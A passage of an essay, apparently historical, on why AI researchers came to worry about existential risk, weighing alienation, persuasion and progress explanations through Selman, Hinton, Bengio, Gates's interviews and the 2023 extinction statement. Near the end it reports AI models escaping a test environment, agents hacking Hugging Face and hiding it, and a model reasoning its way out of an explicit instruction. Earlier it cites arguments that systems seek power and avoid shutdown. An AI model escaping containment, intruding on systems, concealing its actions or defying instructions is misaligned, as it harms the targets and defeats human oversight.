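| Persuasion | People who have read or heard the arguments | After a book or a conversation, even with no new system to look at | An argument |
| Progress | People who have seen the new systems, whatever they have read | Soon after a technical advance, with a relapse if progress seems to stall | A system |

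All three hypotheses could be partly true, even of the same person. A researcher could have disliked LessWrong in 2010, been astonished by a language model in 2023, and then read Bostrom to work out why it might be dangerous. The hypotheses are also hard to tell apart by timing. Deep learning took off in 2012 and *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so a researcher who began to worry in 2015 could have been responding to either.

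### The change of mood by 2015

Bart Selman, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, later described how his colleagues' views had changed. He did so at the Puerto Rico meeting, in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" on 4 January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's programme.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for that session, Selman recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. The panel felt that the warnings, which had come from outside AI, were "too alarmist". Five years later, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

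The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed many methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply information about the machine's surroundings. Nothing could do that well, and even Stanley, a famous self-driving car from 2005, drove "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could apply decades of older work to the real world. Selman added that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, and the field hadn't predicted their success.

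Selman didn't include any book or argument among his reasons, although Bostrom spoke in the same session and *Superintelligence* had come out only about six months earlier. This is good evidence for the progress hypothesis. His remark about alarmism also gives the alienation hypothesis some support, at least for 2009. But he was reporting his impression of other people's opinions, and no survey from those years can confirm it.

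In his recommendations for AI researchers, Selman borrowed from the people who had sounded alarmist. He said his colleagues had reached no consensus, and that building safeguards into AI systems was more promising than trying to restrict the technology. One of his suggestions was "Friendly AI by design", which he credited to Russell, although the term came from Yudkowsky.

Nearly three years later, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a similar account in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017. He wrote that his views on AI risk had evolved. Ten years earlier, in his view, nobody could have been confident that known methods would work so well with just faster computers and more data. By 2017 such a system had learned to beat every human at Go without studying any human games, and he thought that "intellectual honesty requires updating". Many of the AI researchers he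 trusted most, though not all, had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying". He was also reading the advocates, since the same passage recommends an essay by Yudkowsky.

In one reply to Aaronson, the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked what was supposed to be scary about AGI. He assumed the fear depended on computers becoming conscious, suggested unplugging any that misbehaved, and admitted he had "literally read nothing on the topic". Early alarm can't have alienated or persuaded people who had never come across the argument, and there were probably still many such people in 2017.

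Some researchers disliked the rhetoric but worked on the problem anyway. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) complained that talk of an "intelligence explosion" made it sound as if researchers were handling "Smartonium", a substance that would explode if anyone piled up enough of it. That same year, he sat on a panel in Puerto Rico and co-wrote the article that introduced his profession to the sorcerer's apprentice problem.

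David Krueger thinks annoyance got researchers involved. In *Diary of a Doomer* he recalls that virtually all AI researchers resented the press coverage of *Superintelligence* as ignorant speculation. He believes that they would happily have ignored the subject, and that they engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. He thinks the resulting discussions were valuable and would not otherwise have happened for a long time.

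This fits the public record, since Etzioni, Brooks and LeCun were mostly answering journalists' questions about Musk and Hawking. It is less clear that having to reply changed anyone's mind, since Ng and LeCun replied more often than almost anyone and neither was persuaded. Krueger himself thinks large language models changed researchers' views more, because researchers could see in them examples of the problems that people in AI safety had been describing for a decade.

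### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. All three had played down the risk of extinction. In spring 2023 Hinton and Bengio reversed their positions, and each explained why at some length.

Hinton left his job at Google that May. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for The Spectator, Lazarus (2023) asked him what had changed. Hinton answered that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and "That shocked me." For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the computer models he was building to imitate them.

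Geoffrey Hinton now suspected that digital intelligence was a better kind of intelligence. Many copies of one model can run on different machines, and when one copy learns something, the rest can have it at once. People have to teach each other slowly. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he gives the example of trying to pass on everything he knew about quantum mechanics. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but said, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

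Hinton said little about the people who had been warning about AI risk for 20 years. He remarked that "a few people believed" machines could get smarter than humans, and told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". The early warnings hadn't persuaded him, but he doesn't sound alienated by them either.

But when he explained how a smarter machine might do harm, he used Omohundro's argument. He told Brown he worried that someone would let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that a system would quickly realise that more control was "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals". In his interview with Lazarus, he compared a disobedient household robot to the sorcerer's apprentice. He didn't tell either interviewer whether he had picked up this reasoning from others or worked it out himself. So PaLM convinced him that very capable machines might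 be close, but it didn't by itself give him a reason to expect them to seek power.

Google had never told him what to say, but he left partly because he thought there was "inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation". Other researchers at AI companies may therefore change their minds some time before they say so publicly.

Bengio's case is a better test, because he had already encountered the arguments more than once. Krueger had put them to him on the laboratory's mailing list, and some years later Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He writes that he understood the danger "intellectually" but hadn't yet taken in, on an emotional level, what it implied for himself and his career. He carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

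When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4, released the following March, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought deep learning most lacked. OpenAI seemed to have achieved this mainly with more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had spent two years on his own method for closing the same gap, so he had reason to think the rest of the gap might close soon. His estimate for human-level AI went from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He started reading more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

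Bengio openly describes what had held him back, including reasoning that many of his colleagues shared. The systems in his laboratory performed so poorly that it was hard to feel threatened by them, and society seemed certain to gain a great deal from AI before any danger arose. He also thought that if human-level AI was far off, it would probably work quite differently from current methods, so nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet. Ng and Karnofsky had said much the same.

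The rest was psychological. Most people want to think their work is good for the world, and Bengio found it painful to think his own research might be helping to cause enormous harm. Time reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of spring to adjust. Baum had predicted something very close to this in 2016, based on the theory of cognitive dissonance.

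Bengio doesn't mention disliking the early advocates or fearing ridicule, so his essay gives the alienation hypothesis no direct support. He does criticise people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, and points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. Krueger, one of the colleagues Bengio thanks at the end of the essay, recalls him making such a dismissive remark himself nine years earlier.

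Bengio encountered broadly the same arguments in 2014, 2019 and 2023. He acted on them only the third time, after the systems had improved, which favours the progress hypothesis. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without concluding that it might lead to human extinction. Bengio may have drawn that conclusion because, unlike most of them, he had read Russell. His account and Hinton's may also be unreliable, because people are not very good at knowing why they changed their minds, and a scientist may find it easier to credit new evidence than to admit that a student had been right.

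Less famous sceptics have described similar changes of mind. When OpenAI built the language model GPT-2, it hosted a dinner for researchers to discuss the possible dangers. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls attending for Google to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but Carlini now says he was "right for the wrong reasons", since the model was harmless only because it was not capable enough to do harm. The people who warned about later systems of the same kind had been right.

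*Rethinking AI* withdrew the main argument of Constantin's April 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which had doubted that machine learning was on course to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. Constantin no longer doubts this, but is still not worried "on an emotional level" and mostly sympathises with AI developers rather than activists. So progress in AI can remove someone's objection without making them an ally.

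### What a conversation could do

If progress were the only explanation, talking to researchers would have little effect in a period without a dramatic new system. In February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, Stanford postdoctoral fellow Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Ninety-two had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and people Gates knew had recommended the other five.

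Gates presented the researchers with two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. The other, from Omohundro, was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. Many of those who disagreed thought that engineers would solve such problems during normal development, or that people would test systems thoroughly before releasing them. Others didn't expect anyone to design an objective with these consequences. Three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

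Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is some of the best evidence for persuasion, since most of these people had been given nothing but a conversation.

It has serious weaknesses, though. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors replied to the invitation, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk, help or earn the fee. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so at least it didn't select people for being worried. The "lasting effect" was self-reported and could have been in any direction.

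Beliefs about progress also affected how people received the arguments. Those who accepted either argument were quite likely to believe that AGI would arrive eventually. People who believed this also tended to accept the arguments, though this link was weaker. Expecting powerful AI therefore seems to have been almost necessary for taking the risk seriously, but it wasn't sufficient. Of 30 people who said at some point in the interview that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might, and four of those nine put it more than 200 years away.

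Gates recorded whether 55 researchers were interested in doing alignment research. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would need to learn more or have a specific question or an incentive. Some of the others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. Such examples were scarce in 2022, and the early advocates had had none.

In a small follow-up described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* (Gates, 2022), Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 authors from leading machine learning conferences. The participants rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series came first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Ajeya Cotra's essay did badly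 and Joe Carlsmith's did worst.

The participants generally preferred technical texts written by machine learning researchers for their peers. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they asked for empirical evidence. Yet effective altruists, who had taken up the cause most eagerly, liked the essays by Cotra and Carlsmith. If researchers still disliked that style in 2022, they probably disliked it in 2010 too, when most writing on AI risk took that form.

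But the ratings may not measure persuasion. One reader of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* pointed out that Steinhardt's winning series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. An article on another subject could have won. The same reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's series and carry on as before, but would come away from Gates's talk at least knowing that alignment was a real field with arguments behind it. Another reader suggested repeating the test with the authors' names swapped to see how much status affected the result. Gates agreed that status mattered, though Gates's own talk had done well even though Gates was not an AI researcher. With only 28 participants, a repeat of the test could easily produce a different exact order.

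### The people early writing brought in

Early writing could also have worked by bringing new people into AI, even if it persuaded no one already there. At first it brought in very few. Krueger believes he was the second person to enter the field largely because he was worried about human extinction, and he started in 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was 13 years old.

His own route fits two of the hypotheses, because he learned why AI mattered from arguments about its dangers, but a technical advance made him act. He knew that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were warning of an AI takeover, and he thought their arguments were pretty good. But he assumed that human-level AI was a century away, and he was considering graduate school in half a dozen subjects. In late 2012 he took Hinton's free online course, saw that neural networks worked, and cut his estimate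 to a couple of decades. He decided that afternoon to join a deep learning group.

The recruits and sympathisers were few, but some became powerful. A group photograph that the Future of Life Institute published from Puerto Rico shows Yudkowsky and Bostrom with Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Paul Christiano. Musk and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year, and Christiano later led alignment research there. Legg had been concerned about AI risk before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* at the start of a post comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* before he co-founded Anthropic.

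People who took the early arguments seriously went on to run several of the most important AI companies, which gave the concern more influence over how people build AI than converting professors would have. But a photograph can't show what brought each person to the subject, and Sutskever came to AI as Hinton's student.

Early alarm may also have contributed to the technical advances that the progress hypothesis treats as independent of it. OpenAI built ChatGPT and GPT-4, the systems that changed Bengio's mind. If early alarm helped create OpenAI, it helped produce the evidence that later persuaded researchers, and perhaps the danger as well. Such worries played no part in the 2012 deep learning breakthrough, which came from Hinton's group while he was ignoring the threat. Large language models would probably have followed anyway, though perhaps later.

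### Making the concern sayable

In spring 2023 a reporter at the White House asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth might die because of AI. The press secretary laughed, and Krueger began his New Scientist article that April with that response. But ChatGPT was already changing how people talked about AI, moving the fear of a takeover "from the movies into sober public discussions", according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025).

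On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that Krueger had initiated. It called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

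The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A researcher who is privately worried may believe that no one else is, and keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Finding one sympathetic colleague doesn't help much, because the rest of the department might still laugh. The statement was a direct attempt to break what Price called a reputation trap, since a public list of eminent names shows worried researchers and their colleagues at the same time that others share the concern.

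The sentence was also easy to sign. It didn't mention superintelligence or robots, explain how extinction might happen, or call for any particular policy. Bengio and Hinton could both sign the May statement, though they had differed over an open letter two months earlier that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Bengio signed that letter, but Hinton told Lazarus that he saw no chance whatsoever of a pause, because China wouldn't stop.

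As with the 2015 letter, readers couldn't tell exactly what each signer of the 2023 statement believed. Two days after it was published, the security expert Schneier (2023), who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he should learn not to sign group statements. He did think catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, but mainly because AI systems and robots act directly on the physical world and one attack can work against every copy.

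The statement achieved its limited aim of showing that some serious AI researchers worried about extinction. But some critics now suspected people who gave such warnings of trying to sell AI, whereas critics in 2012 had treated them as cranks. The Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, because the executives who signed were selling the technology. This suspicion doesn't fit the history well, because the warnings predate all of the companies, but it was almost inevitable once company heads had signed.

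### Those who stayed opposed

Progress in AI evidently doesn't persuade everyone who sees it. LeCun heard the same alarm as Hinton and Bengio, knew the technology as well as they did, and saw the same language models. He still considers talk of existential risk ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, and describes AI as an amplifier of human intelligence. He isn't good evidence that early alarm alienated researchers either, because his reasons have stayed much the same since 2016 and concern how people will design machines, so he could have reached the same position without any science-fiction associations.

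Stronger evidence for alienation comes from the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes AI ethics as the study of harms from present technology, such as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The quarrel dates from about 2016, when some researchers began to complain that talk of superintelligence was a distraction. By November 2022 Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, was joking that the two communities "despise each other" like the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

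The complaints multiplied after the two open letters of 2023. In a televised debate that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed existential risk as "just science fiction", and Meredith Whittaker called it a "ghost story". *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the factions in the AI risk debate, conceded that the fears sounded like science fiction but said that "these people are serious".

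Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, had expected to find AI safety researchers and AI ethicists telling each other to be quiet. He found that nearly all such demands came from the ethicists. On the safety side, Hinton considered being replaced by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he said in the same sentence that those needed urgent attention.

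The ethicists mainly claim that alarm about extinction draws attention and money away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against this claim, as do two earlier studies. Grunewald examined several measures of attention to AI ethics after the spring of 2023 and found a substantial increase during the rest of that year. Much else happened in those months, so the letters may not have caused the increase. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. Häggström calls neither study conclusive.

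Early advocates' backgrounds clearly did lasting damage to the field's reputation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that AI safety belongs to a family of movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky started out in several of these movements. According to Häggström, Torres distrusts even people who want to slow AI down, because they come from the same tradition as those who want to speed it up and might join them once they thought alignment was solved. Progress in AI cannot remove this objection, and may even strengthen it for critics who see superintelligence as a bad project in itself.

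Häggström also suspects that habit plays a part. Ethicists often begin talks by declaring science-fiction scenarios out of scope, sometimes with a reference to *The Terminator*. He suggests that they may have started doing this only to seem level-headed, then come to believe through repetition that the subject is silly. He labels this speculation. Some ethicists have considered the argument and found it weak, although he thinks they rarely explain why.

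### After the agents broke out

Concern has not risen steadily since 2023. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* observed that people had started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and had stopped discussing the end of the world. The progress hypothesis predicts that concern will fall when progress seems to stall. But AI kept improving through those months, so public concern must have depended on what people noticed as well as on what the systems could do. Bengio, who followed the research closely, remained concerned. Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned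 as Ever About Human Extinction* reports that he founded LawZero, a non-profit for building safe AI, in 2025.

People took notice again in summer 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the open internet. About 700 AI agents then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete a test, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta disclosed other autonomous attacks, by models that already had internet access. ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that in all these cases the companies had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do.

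In 2008, Omohundro told his audience that a chess machine would try to break into other computers to achieve its goal, not out of malice. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no malice toward the company either. For at least one person already familiar with the arguments, the incident made the risk feel real in a way that years of reading had not. The EA Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes being especially struck by a model that reasoned its way out of obeying an explicit instruction.

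In September the heads of the companies called for a slower pace. Amodei warned of "serious" risks, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Musk referred to his 2014 post about nuclear weapons. They were repeating warnings that people had laughed at a small institute for making.

Experts still disagreed about the risk of extinction. Business Today reported on 21 September that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone, while another pointed out that developments once dismissed as speculative had become increasingly plausible. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, told ABC that he found it credible that AI could escape human control, but was unsure whether systems could keep improving themselves. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University had yet to hear "a compelling argument of how it could materially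 happen". He thought shortages of chips, data centres and good training data would hold the models back, and was more worried that somebody would use one to make a biological weapon.
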